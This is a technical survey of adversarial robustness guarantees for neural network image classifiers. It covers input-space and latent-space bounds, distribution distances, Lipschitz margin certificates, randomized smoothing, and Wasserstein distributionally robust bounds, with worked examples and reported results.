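# Latent-space and input-space guarantees of adversarial robustness for neural networks

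## What does a robustness guarantee promise, and where in a network can it be stated?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. These models are mostly neural networks, which are functions built from a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical bound on the harm such changes can do. It can be about the raw input, such as the pixels of an image, or about the numbers that a middle layer computes from that input. The two kinds of guarantee have similar forms but bound different quantities, and deriving one from the other takes extra work.

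An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers identified the problem a little over a decade ago. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by adding a malicious perturbation at test time. Szegedy's group independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example".

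Small changes to many pixels can add up to change a classifier's output. Suppose a greyscale image of a handwritten 3 has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. It classifies the image as "3" if the total is positive and "8" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the image scores 1.0. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.03 darkens those with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones. If no pixel is too close to 0 or 1 to change by the full 0.03, each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, and all 784 together lower it by 1.176. The score drops to −0.176 and the classification becomes "8", although the picture looks much the same. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically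 moving the score by about 0.04.

Whether the attack works depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines it as a ball around the clean input, for instance all images within Euclidean distance $r$. The toy example instead limits how much the attacker can change each pixel. If that limit is lowered from 0.03 to 0.025, the score can drop by at most 0.98, so we know without running an attack that no allowed change can alter the answer "3".

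Adversarial risk turns the idea into a figure for a whole population of inputs. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, with a loss $\ell$ that measures how bad a prediction is, it amounts to

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For each input $x$ with true label $y$, the loss is measured under the worst change $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, then averaged over inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under at least one allowed change. That share includes inputs the model misclassifies without any attack, which are the only ones counted when $\varepsilon=0$.

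### The encoder and the head

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, write a classifier as $f=h\circ g$. The encoder $g$ turns an input into a list of features, and the head $h$ turns features into a prediction. One can split the network this way after any layer. The space of these features is called the latent space, or feature space.

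Now there are two places to write a guarantee:

$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x),\qquad\qquad \|z'-g(x)\|\le\rho\;\Rightarrow\; h(z')=h(g(x)).$$

The statement on the right involves only the head, which may be a single linear layer and easy to analyse. But the attacker usually controls only $x$, so the reachable features are those of the form $g(x+\delta)$ for an allowed $\delta$. Some of these features can lie outside the ball of radius $\rho$, where the feature guarantee doesn't apply. The reachable features can also occupy only a small part of the ball, in which case most of the guarantee concerns features that no permitted image produces.

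Split computing is an exception. A phone runs the first layers and sends the features to a nearby server, which runs the rest. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) considers attackers who intercept that transmission and perturb the features. For these attackers, $\rho$ is the relevant radius. Unlike pixels, which run from black to white, features have no natural range, so it is harder to say what counts as a small change.

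The choice of units also matters in the ordinary setting. If every feature is divided by 100 and the head first multiplies its input by 100, the classifier and the images that fool it stay the same, but every movement in feature space is a hundredth as large. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason for measures of feature robustness that don't depend on scale. A feature-space distance is almost meaningless without information about the head or the encoder.

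### Measuring how far things move

The basic tool for a single function is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two points. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

An encoder with Lipschitz constant $L=5$ turns a pixel change of length 0.1 into a feature change of length at most 0.5. For a classifier, $L$ has to bound the change in the scores rather than in the predicted label, because at the boundary between classes an arbitrarily small input change can change the label, so no finite $L$ would hold.

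Many results concern whole populations instead. If $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs, the encoder produces a distribution of features called the pushforward. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) has the general formula, which for an encoder reads

$$g_\sharp\mu(B)=\mu\big(g^{-1}(B)\big).$$

The probability that features fall in a region $B$ is the probability of drawing an input that the encoder maps to $B$. This distribution over features is called the pushforward, and encoding randomly drawn images gives samples from it. Clean images and attacked images each give a pushforward, and the question is how far apart the two are.

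The answer depends heavily on the distance. Suppose the clean data sit on a line, half at 0 and half at 1, and an attack shifts every point to the right by 0.01.

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any one event:

$$TV(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Take the event "the point is exactly 0 or exactly 1". It has probability 1 for clean data and 0 for attacked data, so the total variation is 1, its maximum. A shift of a billionth would give the same answer. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that two distributions concentrated on single points are always at distance 1 unless the points coincide, and calls the measure too crude for such cases. (Some texts put a factor 2 in front, so that it runs from 0 to 2. Here it runs from 0 to 1.)

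The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the average, over draws from $P$, of the logarithm of how much likelier the draw is under $P$ than under $Q$:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

For discrete distributions, a sum replaces the integral. KL is not symmetric, and it is infinite whenever $P$ assigns positive probability to an event that has zero probability under $Q$. In the example, it is infinite in both directions.

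The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, takes geometry into account. Think of each distribution as a pile of sand. The distance is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\big[\|x-x'\|\big],$$

where $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all transport plans, meaning all ways of pairing off the mass of $P$ with the mass of $Q$. On a line, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves, matching the points in order is optimal. So 0 goes to 0.01, 1 goes to 1.01, and the distance is 0.01. The crossed plan, 0 to 1.01 and 1 to 0.01, would cost 1 on average.

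This is a small version of an example from *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), where a vertical line segment slides sideways by $\theta$. The Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted segments is $|\theta|$, while total variation is 1 and KL is infinite for every nonzero $\theta$. The paper is about training image generators, where a distance that doesn't shrink as the model approaches the data gives no direction for improvement. The same defect hurts robustness bounds, because attackers make small shifts.

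But a small $W_1$ still allows a few large moves, since moving one percent of the data a distance of 1 also gives an average of 0.01. The variant $W_\infty$ measures the longest move in the plan instead of the average. Zhu and colleagues prove that adversarial risk with budget $\varepsilon$ equals the highest ordinary error rate over all input distributions within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean one.

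The last distance comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one distribution and then have to work on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, are the standard reference. Fix a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers. The HΔH-divergence, in the compact form used in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), is

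$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_P[h\ne h']-\Pr_Q[h\ne h']\big|.$$

The divergence measures how much more often two classifiers in the class can disagree on one distribution than on the other. In the example, let $\mathcal H$ contain every classifier that cuts the line at one threshold. Classifiers with thresholds at −0.005 and 0.005 disagree only between those values, so they disagree on the clean point at 0 but on no attacked point. The resulting gap of one half is the largest for any pair, and the divergence is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. If $\mathcal H$ contains only classifiers with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence falls to 0, because no data lie in that range before or after the attack.

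That dependence on the class is deliberate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives two reasons for moving away from total variation: nobody can estimate it from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and it does not depend on which classifiers are being considered, which makes the resulting bounds very loose. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2020) applies the idea to attacks by treating clean and attacked data as the two domains.

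None of these distances alone determines how much damage an attack does. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 predicts the same labels before and after the shift, even though the total variation is at its maximum. Moving the threshold to 0.005 makes the shift change the predicted labels on half the data, even though the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Bounding the damage also requires information about the classifier, such as a Lipschitz constant for its loss or membership in $\mathcal H$.

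### What a bound is about

Results in this area can share most of their notation and still differ in what they establish, in three respects.

The distances between distributions above are aggregate distances, which compare all the clean features with all the attacked features without matching each attacked point to its clean one. The paired displacement, $\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|$, is the distance between one input's features before and after its own attack. Its average is never smaller than $W_1$ between the two feature distributions, because $W_1$ is the minimum average distance over all transport plans, and the attack's own pairing is one of those plans. Both equal 0.01 in the example, but they can differ. If the attack only makes inputs swap features with each other, the aggregate distance is zero while the average paired displacement is positive.

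A bound can also hold on average over a population or for one given input. Adversarial risk is an average, so a risk of 1 percent could mean that failures are spread evenly, or that an attacker can flip the prediction for every member of a class that makes up 1 percent of the data. Zargarbashi and colleagues call these guarantees marginal and pointwise, and theirs is marginal. With their tolerance at 5 percent, the expected share of future inputs that the system approves despite a flipped prediction is at most 5 percent. They state that this guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input, class or subpopulation.

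A robustness claim can rest on a proved bound or an estimate. An attack is a search, and a successful one shows that the model is vulnerable. Zhao warns that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness, because the search may have been too weak or the gradients that steer it uninformative. For one input, the shortest successful attack found is an upper bound on the true safe radius, and a proof gives a lower bound. Adversarial training, which fits a network to attacked versions of its training data, relies on estimates. Brau and colleagues point out that it can only approximate the worst attack, so the quantity it minimises is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Distances computed from a sample of features are also estimates. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, combines the two. Its radius comes from a theorem, but the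 vote shares are estimated by sampling, so the result holds with a chosen level of confidence.

### What a certificate needs

A certificate is a computed proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's prediction:

$$\mathrm{cert}(x)=1\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le r.$$

The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which the proof holds. Failure to certify an input doesn't show that the input is vulnerable, and a loose method will fail to certify many safe inputs. A certificate requires a proof about a specific input, so neither an estimated distance nor a population average qualifies.

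A robustness guarantee also needs a radius in the space where the attacker makes changes. For the handwritten 3, the same classifier has a certified radius of about 0.0255 under a threat model that limits the change to each pixel, and about 0.714 under one that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Neither radius covers an attacker who rotates the picture by a few degrees, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise this gap as an objection to certificates of this type in general. If the radius is in feature space and the attacker can't change the features directly, someone still has to work out which pixel changes keep the features within it.

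A valid certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If the model is confidently wrong at $x$, the certificate shows that it stays wrong nearby. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide more of an appearance of security than actual security. Adversarial examples can have certificates too, so a user can't tell from a certificate whether anybody has tampered with the input.

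A certificate does not show whether an input has been tampered with, but how much this matters depends on the attacker. If the attacker cannot move an input by more than $r$, and the input that arrives has a certificate of radius $r$, then the clean original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label, so any tampering has not changed the label. Attackers who go beyond $r$, or who make changes that the norm doesn't measure, can change the label, and the certificate cannot be used to detect either.

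Finally, the computation has to be feasible. Deciding exactly whether a prediction is robust is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common type of unit, so the worst-case running time of a verifier that always gives an answer is believed to grow exponentially with the network's size. Methods that scale better have other drawbacks. A network with a known Lipschitz constant yields a certificate from a single run, but its designers have to constrain the layers to keep that constant small. Randomized smoothing works with almost any model but needs many runs. In an experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 runs per image to certify 70 percent of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.14. Their substitute, which needs fewer runs, approved 56 percent with 51 runs per image, 50 to choose the label and one to decide on approval,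 but it does not provide the pointwise guarantee.

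## How are guarantees stated on raw inputs?

The cheapest certificate needs two things: the scores that a network gives to an input, and a Lipschitz constant for those scores. Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores, one per class, and let $y$ be the class with the highest score. The margin is the lead of $y$ over the runner-up,

$$M(x)=F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x),$$

and an attacker who wants a different label has to remove it.

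If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, a change $\delta$ moves the list of scores by a length of at most $L\|\delta\|$. The lead shrinks fastest when that movement lowers $F_y$ and raises another score $F_j$ by the same amount. A movement of length $s$ then shifts each of the two by $s/\sqrt2$, so the gap between them shrinks by $\sqrt2\,s$. For every other class $j$, therefore,

$$F_y(x+\delta)-F_j(x+\delta)\;\ge\;F_y(x)-F_j(x)-\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|,$$

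and the prediction cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the margin certificate. Brau and colleagues generalize it to other norms. If the threat model limits how much each pixel can change, and $L$ bounds the largest change in any one score, the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2.

Suppose the Lipschitz constant $L$ is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.4. The margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is $0.7/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.495. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the margin to 7 and $L$ to 10, so the radius doesn't change. A large margin is therefore little evidence of robustness unless $L$ is also known. An ordinary network can have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-constrained one, yet a far smaller change to the input can reduce that margin to zero.

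Finding a good value of $L$ is the hard part. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but often a very loose one. For example, suppose one layer stretches horizontal distances by 10 and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every point where it was, so the true constant is 1, but the bound is 10 × 10 = 100. The certified radius is then 100 times smaller than the one the true constant would give.

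Designers avoid this by making the weight matrices orthogonal, so that they preserve lengths. The layers' Lipschitz constants are then all 1, and so is their product. Designers also need a training loss that rewards wide margins. Without one, Brau and colleagues point out, a network with constant 1 can produce certificates that are correct but close to zero.

This method doesn't work for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. In their attention layers, the input determines the weights that multiply it, so no finite $L$ bounds how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

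### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing yields a certificate for networks with no useful Lipschitz constant. It takes a vote of the classifier $f$ over many copies of the input, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel. (The noise can also go into the features of a hidden layer, which gives a radius in feature space.) Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label $A$, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Delattre and colleagues credit the standard radius to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter:

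$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. How much of its share can $A$ lose? That depends on which noisy images $f$ labels $A$, and the worst case is the one where $A$ gets exactly the images lying furthest back, opposite to the direction of the move, because those become rarest afterwards. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics makes this precise.) So in the worst case a flat boundary, perpendicular to the move, separates $A$ from the rest. Measured in units of $\sigma$ from the centre of the cloud, the boundary sits at $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, since that leaves $A$ with a share of $p_A$. After the move it sits at $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma$.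 The same argument for $B$ gives

$$p_A'\ge\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big),\qquad p_B'\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma\big).$$

$A$ is still ahead if $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma>\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma$, and solving for $r$ gives $R$.

Take $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$, so $R\approx0.25\times2.56=0.64$. At that distance the worst case has both labels at exactly one half.

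Smoothing gives a Lipschitz bound when $\Phi^{-1}(p_k(x))$ is used as the score of class $k$. By the derivation above, moving the input by $r$ changes each score by at most $r/\sigma$, so each score has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$ for any underlying network. In the example the constant is 2 and the margin is 2.56. The derivation bounds each score separately, so the two scores in the margin could both change by the full amount in opposite directions, and the divisor is $2L=4$ instead of $\sqrt2L$. The radius is again $2.56/4=0.64$. More noise gives a smaller constant, but it also blurs the images and brings the shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ closer together.

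Because $p_A$ is an estimate, users substitute a lower confidence bound, which limits the radius they can certify. If all 1,950 noisy copies get the label $A$, the true share is at least 0.9965 with 99.9 percent confidence, so with $\sigma=0.5$ the radius cannot exceed about 1.35. Certifying a larger radius requires more samples or more noise.

Many implementations also replace $p_B$ by its largest possible value, $1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This doesn't change the radius in the example. But if $A$ has a share of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.2, the short formula certifies nothing, while the full one gives a radius of about 0.18. The full formula needs confidence bounds on several shares that hold simultaneously. Delattre and colleagues show with a counterexample that some earlier papers got these bounds wrong by dividing the permitted error between only two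 classes. Dividing it among all 1,000 classes of ImageNet is valid but makes the bounds looser than necessary, so they group the unlikely classes and divide the error among the groups.

### What current methods certify

As of January 2026, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) had the best results for Lipschitz-constrained networks. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, because keeping the matrices orthogonal took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues use an optimizer that moves directly along the set of orthogonal matrices, and most updates need at most five extra matrix multiplications. They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with a one-position shift of some channels. This choice follows from their proof that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one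 nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means that it only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The network needs little enough computation to scale to 2 billion parameters.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet. All radii are Euclidean, and all figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1 |
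|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, extra generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

The ImageNet rows are two separate networks, and the one trained for the larger radius has 16 points lower clean accuracy. At radius 1, the best earlier certified accuracy in the comparison was 14.2 percent. The lead is much smaller at radius 0.14, where an earlier network, BRONet, reached 40.7 percent with 86 million parameters and extra generated training images, or 37.6 percent without those images. Width helps more than depth. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, going from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, while going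 from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2 to 26.8 percent. The largest network takes 17.8 minutes for one pass over the ImageNet training data on a machine with eight H100 processors.

Smoothing is still well ahead on ImageNet at the small radius. In the experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, it reached a certified accuracy of 56.1 percent at 0.14, compared with 41.2 percent for the 2-billion-parameter network, but it took 2,000 runs per image instead of one. They also tried running the full vote only on images that a quick test rejects. This approved 72 percent of images with an average of 829 runs, but provided only their marginal guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network and fits a formula to the resulting class probabilities. It reports certifying nearly ten times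 as fast as standard smoothing on both datasets, with higher certified accuracy.

Differences of a few points between methods may partly reflect the random seed used in training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, identical except for the seed. Accuracy averaged 99.47 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. They ran a leading verifier, a program that searches for a proof of robustness, on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image and a permitted change of 0.007 per pixel. The share of images it certified averaged 54.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a task of detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these deviations with the largest gains reported in 11 papers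 on certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*, which range from 2 to just under 10 points. None of the 11 papers gives confidence intervals.

Those gains may still be real. The ten networks had ordinary training, which did nothing to encourage certifiable predictions, and the 28.9 comes from the perturbation size where about half the images pass, where the spread should be widest. Networks with orthogonal layers and wide-margin training may vary far less, but nobody can tell from the published figures, which is Le and Cao's complaint. The spread affects claims that one training method beats another, but not the validity of any one certificate, since each is a proof about a particular trained network.

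### Bounding the average damage by a distance between distributions

Everything so far concerns one input at a time. The alternative is to bound the average damage by the distance between the clean and the attacked distribution. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, prove a bound of this kind for classifiers with two classes. Write $P$ for the clean distribution, $Q$ for the attacked one, and $R_P(h)$ and $R_Q(h)$ for the error rates of a classifier $h$ on each. Then

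$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+d_1(P,Q).$$

The distance $d_1$ is the $L^1$ divergence, which is twice the total variation. If $Q$ comes from the strongest attack on $h$, the left-hand side is the adversarial risk.

To prove the bound, let $E$ be the set of inputs that $h$ labels wrongly. The clean risk is $P(E)$ and the adversarial risk is $Q(E)$. These are two probabilities of the same event, so they differ by at most the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is $\tfrac12 d_1$. This is twice as tight as the bound in the theorem, which uses $d_1$.

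Treating errors before and after the attack as the same event requires an assumption. An input counts as an error when its predicted label differs from its true label, so $E$ is a single set only if the true labels follow the same rule before and after the attack. Zhang and colleagues assume that no permitted change alters the true label, which they regard as close to a definition of a valid attack. General results in domain adaptation don't make this assumption, so they include an extra constant for the disagreement between the two labelling rules, which remains however small the distance is.

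The assumption that changes within the budget preserve an image's label is reasonable for small budgets. For example, changing each pixel of a handwritten 3 by 0.03 does not make it an 8. The assumption can't hold for large budgets, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which can't be both a 3 and an 8. It also can't hold at every point of pixel space, even for a tiny budget, because a chain of small steps leads from any 3 to any 8, and if no step changed the label, all images would have the same label. The assumption must therefore apply only to images that actually occur. Clean images of different classes must lie more than twice the budget apart, or an attacker could bring them to the same point.

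A bigger problem is the size of $d_1$. An error rate never exceeds 1, so the bound is trivial once $d_1$ reaches 1, and image attacks typically push $d_1$ to its maximum of 2. Image files usually store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attack that adds 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds 7.65 on this scale, so attacked images contain pixel values that no clean image has. The event "every pixel value is a whole number" has probability 1 before the attack and 0 after it, which makes $d_1$ equal to 2. Rounding the attacked images removes this difference but leaves others. For example, clean scans of digits often have a pure black background, while attacked ones have a background speckled with dark grey.

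$d_1$ does not depend on the classifier, so the bound is then as useless for a network that withstands every permitted attack as for one that fails on all of them.

### The defence built on this theorem

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to motivate a defence. If a detector flags inputs whose distribution differs from that of clean data, an attacker must bring $Q$ closer to $P$ to evade it, which by the theorem limits the damage. This argument is convincing only where $d_1$ is well below 1.

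Zhang and colleagues' defence uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in place of $d_1$, because nobody can estimate $d_1$ reliably from samples. The MMD compares the average similarity of points within each sample with the average similarity across the two samples. If two distributions each sit on a single point, 0.01 apart, and similarity is measured with a Gaussian curve of width 1, the MMD between them is about 0.01, while $d_1$ is 2. A small MMD therefore doesn't ensure that the right-hand side of the theorem is small, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the defence.

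DDAD first tunes the similarity measure, which uses both the pixels and the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, to separate clean from attacked images as sharply as possible. It then trains a denoiser, a network that cleans up attacked images, to reduce the measured discrepancy while keeping the classification correct. Once trained, the system compares each batch of 100 images with a reference batch of clean ones. If the discrepancy is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, it goes through the denoiser first.

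On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, a standard network with DDAD correctly classified 94.2 percent of clean images and 67.5 percent of attacked ones. The best adversarially trained network of the same size in the comparison scored 87.5 and 63.4 percent. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, DDAD scored 78.6 and 53.9 percent, while the competing method that did best on attacked images scored 70.7 and 42.2 percent. The attacks on DDAD were designed with full knowledge of the defence, but the figures are still estimates, not proved bounds.

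The method is less accurate on batches that mix clean and attacked images. When Zhang and colleagues raised the attacked share to 30 percent, accuracy fell from above 90 percent to about 80, because the system often classified the whole batch as clean and skipped the denoiser. A few attacked images among many clean ones therefore tend to get through untreated. The published version of the paper, *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang et al., 2025), calls the method DAD. *USAD* (2026), which presents a later detection method, argues that MMD misses typical signs of attacked images, such as unusually spread-out features and predictions that change under small perturbations.

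### Loss slope times radius

The Wasserstein distance avoids the overlap problem, because it grows with how far the inputs move. Let $\ell$ be a loss with Lipschitz constant $L_\ell$ in the input. Take any transport plan $\gamma$ that pairs clean inputs $x$ with attacked inputs $x'$ and keeps labels fixed. Then

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\mathbb E_\gamma\big[\ell(x')-\ell(x)\big]\le L_\ell\,\mathbb E_\gamma\|x'-x\|.$$

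Choosing the cheapest plan turns the last average into $W_1(P,Q)$. So for every distribution within distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean one,

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\le\mathbb E_P[\ell]+L_\ell\,\varepsilon.$$

An attack raises the average loss by at most $L_\ell$, the Lipschitz constant of the loss, times the radius. If an attack shifts every input by 0.01 and $L_\ell$ is 5, the average loss rises by at most 0.05, even when the total variation between the clean and attacked distributions is at its maximum. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, $L_\ell$ is at most $\sqrt2$ times the Lipschitz constant of the scores, by the same argument as in the margin certificate.

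The bound can be loose, since $L_\ell$ is the steepest slope anywhere. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which all the data sit at the point 2, and the loss rises with slope 1 up to the point 1 and with slope ½ after that. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the worst-case loss rises by only $\varepsilon/2$, because an attacker raises the loss by moving the data up from 2, where the slope is ½. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) replaces the steepest slope with the slopes at the data. For the $W_\infty$ ball, the worst-case loss is approximately the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the average slope. For the ball based on $W_2$, which averages squared distances, the root-mean-square slope replaces the average. These slopes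 can be much smaller than $L_\ell$, but the approximations are accurate only as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, so at any actual radius they are estimates and not bounds.

The Wasserstein bound covers ordinary attacks, which perturb each input separately. Pairing each input with its attacked version gives a transport plan, so if no input moves further than $\varepsilon$, the attacked distribution lies inside the Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

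The ball contains much more than that, since $W_1$ limits only the average distance that inputs move. An attacker may leave nine inputs in ten unchanged and move the tenth by $10\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=8/255$ per pixel, that is a plainly visible change of 0.31 to each pixel. Under $W_2$, the tenth input may move by about $3.2\varepsilon$. Bai and colleagues explain that this flexibility helps the attacker, who can make small changes to images near a decision boundary and larger changes to images further away.

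Le and colleagues measured how much it helps. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, they collected candidate attacked versions of each image, searched for points just across the decision boundary, and solved a linear program to allocate the budget optimally. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any attack they compared, for one network per dataset.

| Test data and budget per pixel | No attack | Every move at most ε ($W_\infty$) | $W_2$ at most ε | $W_1$ at most ε |
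|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 25.19 | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.45 | 27.68 | 4.09 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92 | 25.26 | 2.65 | 0.00 |

So any valid bound on the error rate over the $W_1$ ball has to be at least 87 percent for the CIFAR-10 network and 100 percent for the other two. The ImageNet figure means that every image could be pushed across a boundary with an average perturbation of no more than 4/255, counting zero for images that were already misclassified. Yet a quarter of those images were still classified correctly under every attack limited to 4/255 per image. When an attacker faces a limit on each image, the $W_1$ bound is higher than it needs to be because it also covers attacks that exceed that limit.

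### When the training loss points the wrong way

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization also uses these balls to train networks, by choosing the network with the lowest worst-case loss over the ball. The goal is a low error rate, but the error has no finite slope at a decision boundary, so training uses a smoother loss such as cross-entropy. In the same revision, Le and colleagues prove that this substitution can fail badly, even when the worst case is computed exactly.

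The first theorem shows that the only loss that always ranks classifiers in the same order as the robust error rate, for every dataset and every radius, is the error rate itself, up to a positive multiple and a constant for each label. The second theorem shows that, for cross-entropy and most other common losses, at any radius there is a dataset on which a classifier that is almost always wrong under attack has a lower worst-case loss than one that is never wrong under attack.

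A network that misclassifies an image can have a lower cross-entropy loss than one that classifies it correctly. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. With ten classes, a network that gives the true class 10.1 percent and each of the others slightly less than 10 percent classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 2.29. A network that gives the true class 49 percent and one other class 51 percent misclassifies it, with a loss of 0.71. If each network produces the same output for every image, no attack can change its loss, so these are also the worst-case losses on a dataset of one image. Training to minimize the worst-case loss therefore favors the network that misclassifies the image.

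This behavior seems rare in real networks, but the evidence comes from only nine. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set, and one of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher loss than the first, for all three kinds of ball. They got a complete reversal in all eight pairs only on single-image datasets chosen to produce it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that lower robust loss means fewer errors, but it doesn't establish how often the order flips in practice.

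There is also the gap between the training data and the population. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that networks trained this way still overfit: past a certain point in training, their robustness on test data gets worse. Their remedy enlarges the set of distributions. After moving the data within a Wasserstein ball, the adversary may also reweight the result, up to a KL divergence of $\gamma$. They prove that the adversarial loss on the whole population is then at most the robust training loss, at a slightly larger radius, with probability at least

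$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ that it takes to cover the space of inputs.

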